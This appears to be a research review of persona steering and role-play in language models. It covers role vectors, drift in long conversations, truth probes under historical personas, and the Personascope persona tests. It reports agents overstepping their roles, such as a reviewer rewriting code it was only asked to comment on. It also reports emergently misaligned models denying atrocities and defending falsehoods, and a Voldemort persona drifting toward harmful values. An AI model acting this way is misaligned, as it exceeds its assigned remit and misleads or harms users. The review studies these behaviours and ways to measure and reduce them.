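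One language model, GPT-4.1 mini, assigned the scores and also identified the roles. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which condition each came from, and agreed with the model on 38 of the 49 pairs where one answer seemed better. This agreement is reasonable support for a difference as large as 22.8 points, but weaker support for small differences between conditions.

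### Stable vectors that barely steer Llama

In Llama, the vectors were about as stable as in Qwen but barely changed the model's behaviour. The largest gain was 7.0 points, at temperature zero. At higher temperatures, the gain was indistinguishable from zero, and at every temperature the vector alone did about 20 points worse than the role prompt. None of the 103 combinations of layer and strength tested on Llama raised the average role score above its level without steering, while 37 of 70 did in Qwen.

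One explanation is that the direction reflects what Llama is writing without influencing it much. In that case, the direction would resemble the truth features that Tiwari and colleagues could read from activations but that had little effect on the answer.

A control experiment makes another explanation more likely: Llama's text may break down before this kind of steering becomes strong enough. The researchers built a vector from the instruction "Always answer in French." and added it in the same way. Qwen then wrote clear, coherent French in 76.7 percent of answers. In Llama, the vector moved the text towards French but made it incoherent at every strength that had a noticeable effect, so the problem is not specific to roles.

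The researchers note that earlier work steered the same Llama model using the difference between two opposite prompts. They computed their own vectors from the difference between a role and the default, so another method might still work for occupations. So far, the Llama results show that the model's activations distinguish the roles, but not that role prompts work through these directions.

### The part that all six roles share

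The role vectors had much in common. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues averaged the six vectors to get a shared direction, then split each vector into a part along that direction and a remainder. The shared part made up 36 to 76 percent of a vector's squared length in Qwen and 65 to 84 percent in Llama.

Two role vectors can have a large part in common and still be distinct. Suppose the lawyer vector is (8, 6, 0) and the professor vector is (8, 0, 6), where the first number is the shared part. Each vector has a squared length of 100, of which 64 comes from the shared part. The angle between the vectors is about 50 degrees, even though the parts they don't share are perpendicular.

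After the researchers subtracted the average of the six vectors, the lawyer and the law professor were 78 to 80 degrees apart in Qwen and 76 degrees apart in Llama. The two legal roles still resembled each other at these angles, because subtracting the average pushes the remainders apart. Six vectors of equal length that add up to zero have an average pairwise cosine of −0.2, which corresponds to an angle of about 102 degrees.

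The researchers steered Qwen with each part separately. The role-specific remainder raised the success rate by 16.9 points, compared with 22.8 for the whole vector, 4.4 for the shared part and 2.4 for a random vector. The shared part was slightly longer than the remainder in this test, so its length does not explain its small effect.

This is the best evidence so far that a small model has a usable direction for a particular occupation, but it does not show that the shared part is unimportant. The success measure is whether the answer sounds like the intended role, so it would largely miss a change common to all roles, such as sounding less like an AI assistant. Gains from the remainder also varied widely by role, from 3.3 to 50.0 points.

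Lu and colleagues offer a possible interpretation of the shared part. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all well above the small-model range. Each model answered 240 questions in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. The role vectors varied most along a direction with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and consultant at the other. The models' default activations were close to the consultant end.

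The researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the average default activation minus the average activation across roles. Compare this with the shared direction in the smaller models:

shared direction = mean(role − default) = −(default − mean(role))

The shared direction is therefore an Assistant Axis with its sign reversed, calculated from six occupations instead of 275 characters. The two may not lie along the same line, however. Lu and colleagues found that many occupations, including lawyer, were already close to the assistant, so the six occupations may differ from the default in another respect. Nobody has yet compared the two directions in the same model.

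Steering away from the assistant along the Assistant Axis made the models more likely to take on a character, while the prompt determined which one. This is the general effect one would expect of a component that roles share. Without steering, Qwen 3 32B introduced itself as a language model even when a system prompt told it to be a debugger. After moderate steering, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. Stronger steering made it talk about praying to a god of code.

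Qwen's default prompt contains a line about the model's identity, which the role prompts replaced. Removing that line could have affected all six vectors, which could also explain part of the shared direction. Llama has no such line, yet its shared part was even larger, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also ruled out answer length and the formatting instructions as explanations.

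### Whether steering makes a role last

Roles fade in long conversations. A vector could in principle prevent this, because a researcher can add it at full strength to every new token. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tested this with 18 conversations per condition, each 30 turns long. The table shows the average role score on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Condition | Qwen, turns 1–5 | Qwen, turns 26–30 | Llama, turns 1–5 | Llama, turns 26–30 |
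|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Role vector | 2.42 | 2.32 | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Both | 2.62 | 2.21 | 2.44 | 2.24 |

The vector did not reliably slow the decline. In Qwen, the rates of decline under steering and prompting did not differ significantly (p = 0.071), and the combination of the two started ahead but lost its lead. Llama's role declined more slowly with steering than with the prompt, but under steering it started much lower and had less room to fall. In the last five turns, Qwen succeeded more often with steering than with prompting, by 13.3 points. The researchers chose that period after seeing their first results, so they treat the lead as suggestive.

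Roles faded under steering even though there was no role prompt to dilute and the added vector was as strong in turn 30 as in turn 1. Competition for attention between the role prompt and newer text therefore cannot fully explain why roles fade. The conversation itself may increasingly pull the model towards its usual behaviour.

The role declined at about the same rate whether the model reprocessed the conversation without steering before each new answer, which was the default, or kept the keys and values it had computed while the vector was active. Keeping the earlier steered activations therefore did not noticeably help sustain the role.

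*Tracing the Persona Circuit* attributes this kind of drift to competition between the character and the default assistant. On this account, the model still represents the requested personality, but too weakly to override its usual style. A small adjustment that strengthened the character signal during generation made characters more consistent in long conversations and largely preserved general reasoning. This seems to conflict with the Qwen result, where a stronger role signal gave only a temporary lead. The two methods may strengthen different things, since the Qwen method added an average direction to a whole layer and the other adjustment was more targeted.

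The Assistant Axis gives some support to the idea that a model continually re-establishes its persona from the conversation. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. These larger models had no role prompt, so the finding may not carry over to an assigned occupation. If it does, a lawyer role could weaken whenever the user asks for something the model associates with its ordinary assistant behaviour, no matter how many turns have passed.

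### Keeping agents within their roles

In multi-agent systems, several copies of a model work together in different roles, and an agent can fail in its role by doing another agent's job. For example, a code reviewer might rewrite a program it was told only to comment on. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, used role vectors to reduce this problem, which they call role overstepping. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems that divide software development among roles such as chief executive, programmer and reviewer.

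They built each vector from the difference in activation at the last prompt token with and without the role instruction, averaged over many tasks. They also trained a linear probe to estimate the probability p that the agent was overstepping its role. At each new token, the system updated the activation at one layer:

h ← h + α × p × v

The number α sets the overall strength. If α is 1, the system adds 90 percent of the role vector when the probe estimates a 90 percent chance of overstepping, and 10 percent when the estimate is 10 percent. The original role instruction stays in the prompt throughout.

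The share of tasks in which at least one agent overstepped its role fell from 42.7 to 7.8 percent in ChatDev with Qwen, and from 25.3 to 7.8 percent in MetaGPT with Llama. Adding examples of good and bad role behaviour to the prompt helped less, with rates of 25.9 and 18.8 percent respectively. The researchers built the vectors and the probe on one set of software tasks and tested them on another, so the effect extended beyond the original tasks.

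Steering at a constant strength reduced overstepping further, to 5.9 percent in ChatDev with Qwen, but it occasionally produced meaningless text and lowered the quality of the finished software. Part of the method's success therefore comes from the probe, which limits unnecessary steering.

Yang and colleagues added the vector to an existing role prompt, which may explain why their Llama result was stronger than the weak steering that Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found in the same model. When Sampedro Mazon and colleagues also combined a vector with a role prompt, at temperature zero, Llama's success rate rose by 7.6 points over the prompt alone. A vector may reinforce a role that the prompt has already established but be unable to create one by itself. The tasks also differ, since staying within a list of duties does not require sounding like a particular person.

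It is less clear that the effect depends on the right role. The main comparisons do not include a random vector or another role's vector. Steering also shortened the agents' work, from 37,700 to 24,300 tokens per task in ChatDev with Qwen, and a reviewer who writes less has fewer chances to start rewriting code. The vector did more than cut answers short, since the quality of the software improved, and some of the shortening may be a result of less overstepping. Giving the reviewer the programmer's vector would test whether the role matters. If the vectors carry specific duties, the reviewer should overstep more often. If overstepping fell anyway, the benefit would have to come from something the two vectors share.

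## Whether a model playing a historical figure represents that figure's beliefs as true

A role can include beliefs as well as a way of speaking. A model told that it is Charles Darwin in 1882 denies any knowledge of DNA. It may also state that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought filled all of space, although its training data contained plenty of text explaining that the aether doesn't exist. In *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such a role changes which statements a model represents as true, or only which ones it makes.

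They worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and repeated the main experiments in Qwen 3 8B. They use "belief" to mean what a probe reads from the activations, and do not claim that the model literally believes anything. The model's answers alone could not show whether it represents the figure's beliefs as true, because a role can change a model's willingness to answer while leaving its knowledge much the same.

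### What a truth probe measures

A linear truth probe turns an activation h into a single score:

score = w · h + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that true statements get positive scores and false ones get negative scores. Suppose an activation is (3, 1), the weights are (1, −2) and b is 0.5. The score is then 3 − 2 + 0.5 = 1.5. The probe is a logistic regression, so the score is the log odds that the statement is true, and 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 82 percent.

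Sturgeon and colleagues trained the probe on the model's activations without a role, using 800 true and 800 false statements from a public collection of simple facts. They then applied the same probe to the model's activations under each role. In layer 30 of Llama, a simple truth such as "the Sun is larger than the Moon" scored about +2, while some outdated scientific claims scored below −7.

The probe is far from perfect on unfamiliar material. When the researchers trained it without one set of statements and then tested it on that set, the layer 30 probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one about 85 percent of the time. The layer 32 probe did so only 70 percent of the time.

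### Falsehoods Darwin believed and falsehoods he rejected

The central comparison is between false statements the figure would have believed and false statements he would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light but rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. A model that relies only on modern knowledge should treat these claims alike, since both are false. If the Darwin role changes what the model represents as true, the model should represent the aether claim as more true, relative to the claim about the Sun, than it does without the role.

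Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 statements of each kind for each of 15 personas. Ten personas were real people, from Thucydides to Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a Victorian spiritualist. Half the statements concerned the persona's own field, and half concerned general knowledge of the time.

The researchers induced the personas in four ways. The lightest was a role prompt. The second gave the model up to 32 biographical questions and answers in its context, without naming the person. The third was fine-tuning on 300 answers another model had written in character. The heaviest was Open Character Training, a longer training procedure designed to instil a character.

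The paper's summary of its methods gives the role prompt as only "You are [Name]", but an appendix states that the prompt also covered the person's era, style and limits of knowledge. The Darwin prompt described him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, and ruled out any knowledge of DNA. The results therefore may not apply to a prompt that gives only a name.

The prompt did make the models take on the role. Asked five questions about name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person, Llama answered as the persona in 100 percent of its replies and Qwen 3 8B in 96.3 percent. On open questions, such as what the persona would do as ruler of the world, prompted models stayed in character less than fine-tuned ones. A judge model rated how far the answers were in character, from 0 to 100. Prompting scored 59.0 in Llama and 58.8 in Qwen, while fine-tuning scored 86.8 and 83.0.

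### The shift and the gap

Two measures are easy to confuse here. The absolute shift is the change in a statement's score when the model takes on the role. The gap compares two such shifts:

gap = shift of believed falsehoods − shift of rejected falsehoods

The table gives the average shifts in layer 30 of Llama, in raw probe scores.

| Kind of statement | Example for Darwin | Role prompt | Fine-tuning |
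|---|---|---|---|
| False, believed at the time | The aether transmits light | −0.91 | −0.07 |
| False, rejected at the time | The Sun orbits the Earth | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| True, accepted at the time | Species evolve by natural selection | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| True in any era | A simple timeless fact | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| Plainly false in any era | An absurd claim | −1.99 | −2.11 |

Under the role prompt, the believed falsehoods moved away from "true". If the claims about the aether and the Sun both started at −3, the average shifts would take them to −3.91 and −4.88, respectively. Both would look more false than before, but the aether claim would be 0.97 higher than the Sun claim.

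The probe's scores fell for every kind of statement, and most for simple truths, so the fall of 0.91 does not show that the model became surer that the aether is a myth. Biographical facts in the context also lowered scores in every category, so adding text before a statement may lower the probe's scores in general. The gap between the two kinds of falsehood is a more useful measure because it removes any fall they share, but a positive gap does not mean that the model has come to represent the aether claim as true.

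In layer 56, the gap under prompting was +0.86, and it was positive for all 15 personas. If the gap is read as log odds, prompting multiplies the odds that the aether claim is true by about 2.4 relative to the odds for the claim about the Sun. That is far too small to move a statement from deep in the false region to the true region.

Qwen 3 8B showed almost no such effect under prompting. Its gap was +0.033, small on any of the study's scales, and only 9 of the 15 personas had a positive gap. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, nine or more would be positive about 30 percent of the time. The clear result for prompting therefore comes only from the 70-billion-parameter model.

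### Irrelevant text can move the measure too

Biographical facts had a larger effect on Qwen, with a raw-score gap of +1.18 when the facts described the right person. Sturgeon and colleagues compared this with facts about the other personas and with two kinds of neutral encyclopedic text.

| Text in the context | Gap in Qwen 3 8B | Gap in Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the right person | +1.18 | +0.88 |
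| Facts about the other personas | −0.27 | +0.67 |
| Text copied from Wikipedia | −0.16 | +0.36 |
| Wikipedia-style text written by a model | −2.24 | +0.33 |

In Qwen, only the right biography produced a positive gap, which suggests that the effect depends on the persona. But the two neutral texts differed by 2.08, more than the 1.45 between the right biography and the wrong ones. Because the measure changes this much with the source of irrelevant facts, it is weak support for claims about roles in an 8-billion-parameter model.

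Llama's results were steadier but less specific to the figure being played. Facts about other historical people produced about three quarters of the gap that facts about the right person did. In a post about the paper, the researchers write that these controls do not reproduce the effect, but that claim is too strong for Llama. Biographies of people from the past may lead the model to favour older views in general, with Darwin's own biography adding a little more.

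If the role replaced the model's beliefs with the figure's, the model should also represent some modern truths as false, such as the claim that the continents drift across the Earth, which Darwin would have rejected. Truths of this kind did not score reliably lower than truths the personas would have accepted, whether the role was set by prompting, biographical facts or fine-tuning. This test gives no sign that the role suppresses modern knowledge, but it is weaker than the test on falsehoods because the two sets of truths covered less similar topics.

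### Prompting compared with training

To compare trained models, Sturgeon and colleagues used a second scale. They set each model's average score for ordinary false statements to 0 and its average for true ones to 1. If those averages were −4 and +4, a statement with a raw score of −1 would score 0.375 on this scale. Results on this scale cannot be compared directly with the raw gap of +0.86.

For comparison, they also tested models trained on harmful advice, mainly bad medical advice. These models had emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training.

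| Training | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | +0.04 | +0.05 | Shift of believed falsehoods |
| Open Character Training | +0.089 | +0.124 | Gap between believed and rejected falsehoods |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.15 | +0.28 | Shift of falsehoods about historical atrocities |

After fine-tuning on a persona, false statements that the figure believed scored 0.36 in Qwen and 0.43 in Llama, still closer to false than to true. Subtracting the shifts that fine-tuning produced gives starting scores of 0.32 and 0.38, so most of the gap between these statements and ordinary falsehoods existed before the model had any role.

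The numbers for character training are gaps, so they could come partly from lower scores for rejected falsehoods. The detailed results show that this training had an effect in the 8-billion-parameter model, although a figure caption in the paper suggests that it did not. The effect in Qwen is small, but it does not depend on one way of measuring. The gap was +0.089 with a probe trained on the modified model and +0.05 with the original probe. When the researchers kept the original probe's direction and reset only the 0 and 1 points, the gap was +0.08 and positive for all 15 personas. The gap also kept 78 percent of its size after they removed the direction that best separated believed from rejected statements.

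In Llama, character training had a wider effect. It raised the probe's scores for falsehoods that the personas believed and lowered its scores for modern truths that they would have rejected, which no lighter method did. The size of the effect is uncertain because it varies with the probe used. In layer 56, the gap was +0.04 with the original probe, +0.201 with a retrained one, and +0.39 with the original probe's direction but new 0 and 1 points.

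The size of the contrast with emergent misalignment also depends on which categories and which probe are used. The +0.15 and +0.28 are averages for the two categories that moved most, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Averaged over all nine categories of harmful claims, the shift is about +0.14 in Llama but only +0.05 in Qwen, close to Qwen's shift after persona fine-tuning. However, for historical denial in Qwen, the original probe gives a shift of +0.52 and the retrained probe only +0.16, so the retrained probe may understate the change.

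The amount of training could also matter, so the researchers trained models to play Ada Lovelace with the same settings and number of examples as the misaligned models. With 7,049 examples, Qwen's shift was −0.05 for the character and +0.29 for emergent misalignment. With 4,000 examples, the shifts were +0.07 and +0.03, respectively. In Llama, the difference had the same sign at both dataset sizes. In the small model, the probe evidence that misalignment goes deeper than role-play depends on the comparison used.

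### Standing by a claim

Behavioural tests separate the two more clearly. The researchers put a false claim into the model's first answer, replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and recorded how often the model defended the claim. In a second test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from it.

After persona fine-tuning, Qwen 3 8B defended the persona's false beliefs in 18.0 percent of cases and reasoned from them in 28.1 percent. Llama defended them in 14.3 percent and reasoned from them in 36.3 percent. The misaligned versions of Llama, Qwen 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B defended their false claims in 48 to 56 percent of cases and reasoned from them in 79 to 82 percent.

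A model can back down from a claim while staying in character. When challenged about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin replied, "I confess I am no physicist," and withdrew the claim, as a modest Victorian naturalist might. But the model's modern knowledge evidently still affected which of the character's claims it would defend. Under the same challenge, the fine-tuned Llama personas defended true statements from their own era 64.9 percent of the time. If modesty were the whole explanation, they would have backed down about as often on true claims as on false ones.

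The misaligned models defended false claims about harmless subjects, such as capital cities, as well as harmful falsehoods, so their high scores partly reflect a general tendency to stick to a false statement already in the conversation. They defended ordinary truths less often than harmful falsehoods, so the scores can't be explained by a simple refusal to back down on anything.

These behavioural figures are for trained models. Sturgeon and colleagues found that, across the four ways of inducing a persona, both Qwen and Llama defended the persona's beliefs more often as the method became more intensive. The models rarely defended falsehoods that the persona would have rejected. Character training made the models behave much like the misaligned ones.

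Anthropic found a similar difference with false facts unrelated to any character. Models given such a fact in the prompt stopped asserting it under pressure, while models trained on synthetic documents about it kept asserting it when challenged directly and when they reasoned for longer. Training can also link a false belief to a name. In *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on documents stating that "Qwen3" held a certain false belief acted on that belief only when the system prompt called it Qwen3. A short role prompt can therefore bring out a belief that earlier training has linked to the role, even if the prompt could not create that belief.

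### Whether the probe reads truth

The finding that role-play is shallow depends on the probe measuring truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may instead track how coherent or likely a statement is. The aether claim is false but plausible and once appeared in serious books, unlike the simple false statements in the probe's training set.

Ordinary plausibility does not explain the gap well, because believed and rejected falsehoods had nearly the same average scores before the model took on a role. Plausibility in context is harder to rule out, because "You are Charles Darwin" makes a sentence about the aether more likely but not one about the Sun orbiting the Earth. A probe that partly measured likelihood would then show a gap even if the role did not change how the model represents truth.

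The researchers reply that a probe trained to separate believed from rejected falsehoods points in a direction nearly perpendicular to the truth probe. This makes it unlikely that the truth probe simply detects what Darwin would have endorsed. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, and the model may represent a claim's likelihood in context along a separate direction. A further test could replace the role prompt with "Here are some things that Charles Darwin wrongly believed." This would also make the aether claim more likely, but without asking the model to accept it. A gap of the same size would suggest that the probe responds to the claim's association with Darwin.

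Another problem is that the statements appeared in the user's turn, so the model processed the aether claim as something a person had told Darwin. A model could play Darwin faithfully without treating every remark from a visitor as true. Sturgeon and colleagues refer to an appendix for a check with the statements in the assistant's turn, but the appendix describes a different test, in which they retrained the probe on plain text in the fine-tuned model and found nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.97.

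They also checked that the original probe, which had seen only plain text, still ranked true statements above false ones inside a chat. It did, although in Llama this held only in the deeper layers, and the probe did no better than chance in the shallow ones. The gap of +0.86 in layer 56 is therefore more reliable than results from earlier layers. The check does not show how the probe would score a claim the model makes itself.

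The challenge test is useful here because it places the claim in the model's own turn. In the fine-tuned Llama personas, the model defended statements with higher probe scores more often. The rate rose from about 7 percent for statements one standard deviation below the average score to 27 percent for those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was modest (0.21), but a probe that measured nothing relevant to the model's behaviour would show none. This behavioural evidence matters because Tiwari and colleagues found that a truth probe can rely on features that have little effect on the answer.

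### When a short prompt matches fine-tuning

Results from Personascope, a set of behavioural tests by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, seem to support the opposite conclusion about prompting. The tests produce two scores from 0 to 1, with a language model as the judge. Persona-adoption depth measures how fully a model identifies as the persona and keeps doing so when told to step out of character. Value drift measures how far the persona changes the model's behaviour, mostly towards harmful or misaligned answers.

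The main comparison used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books.

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical facts in the context | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, active only with a special tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Role prompt with an instruction to stay in character | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| "You are Lord Voldemort." | 0.85 | 0.18 |

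A short role prompt scored better than fine-tuning on both adoption and value drift, although fine-tuning did better on a few of the separate measures of drift. Four versions of the prompt that included an instruction to stay in character all scored at least 0.91 for adoption and 0.56 for drift. A second judge model ranked the methods in the same order.

The bare name was the exception, since it made the model identify as Voldemort but produced less than a third of the drift. Naming a role can therefore have quite a different effect from instructing the model to act on it, which is one reason the difference between the two descriptions of Sturgeon and colleagues' prompt matters.

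The result also depends on the model. Berczi and colleagues call GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B permissive because both readily take on a persona. With the Voldemort prompt, Llama's adoption score was 0.96, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.35. The researchers tested fine-tuning only in GPT-4.1, with Voldemort and Stalin, so they could not directly compare prompting and fine-tuning in Llama.

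A reader of the post doubted that the result would hold more widely, citing the 2025 paper on Open Character Training, in which prompting and training could differ greatly on adversarial prompts. The reader also asked whether a 70-billion-parameter model is much better than an 8-billion-parameter one at following a system prompt. Personascope's experiments included no 70-billion-parameter model, so they leave this question open.

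In Sturgeon and colleagues' tests, which did not use adversarial prompts, prompting worked about as well in Qwen 3 8B as in Llama, with adoption scores of 58.8 and 59.0 on the open questions. The small model could therefore follow a role prompt under ordinary conditions. Fine-tuning scored about 24 to 28 points higher in both models. The fine-tuned models also had the role prompt during the test, so the training could add to the prompt, whereas Berczi and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives. This difference may explain why the result appears to contradict Personascope.

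The two studies also use "depth" in different senses. A model gets a high adoption score in Personascope if it keeps identifying itself as Voldemort, but its activations could still represent every false statement Voldemort made as false. The value drift score would not show whether they did, because five of its six parts concern refusals and harmful values. Marie Curie, the harmless persona in the study, reached deep adoption with almost no drift. A model playing Darwin could get the same two scores whether it represented the aether as real or only recited the theory.

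A role prompt can control a model's identity and behaviour as strongly as some kinds of fine-tuning while barely changing a truth probe's output. Both findings come from Llama 3.3 70B, but from different personas and prompts.

### Models with 1 to 3 billion parameters

Neither study establishes anything about models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Sturgeon and colleagues tested no model smaller than Qwen 3 8B, and the smallest model of known size in Personascope was Llama 3.3 70B.

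Repeating the probe experiment in a smaller model could be difficult. In a discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise*, a researcher who had tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters reported that truth probes seemed to generalise better to new kinds of statement in the larger models. If this trend holds below 7 billion parameters, a probe that finds no change when a 1-billion-parameter model plays Darwin might be a poor measure of truth in that model. Researchers would first have to show that the probe can tell true from false statements about Victorian science with the role prompt in place.
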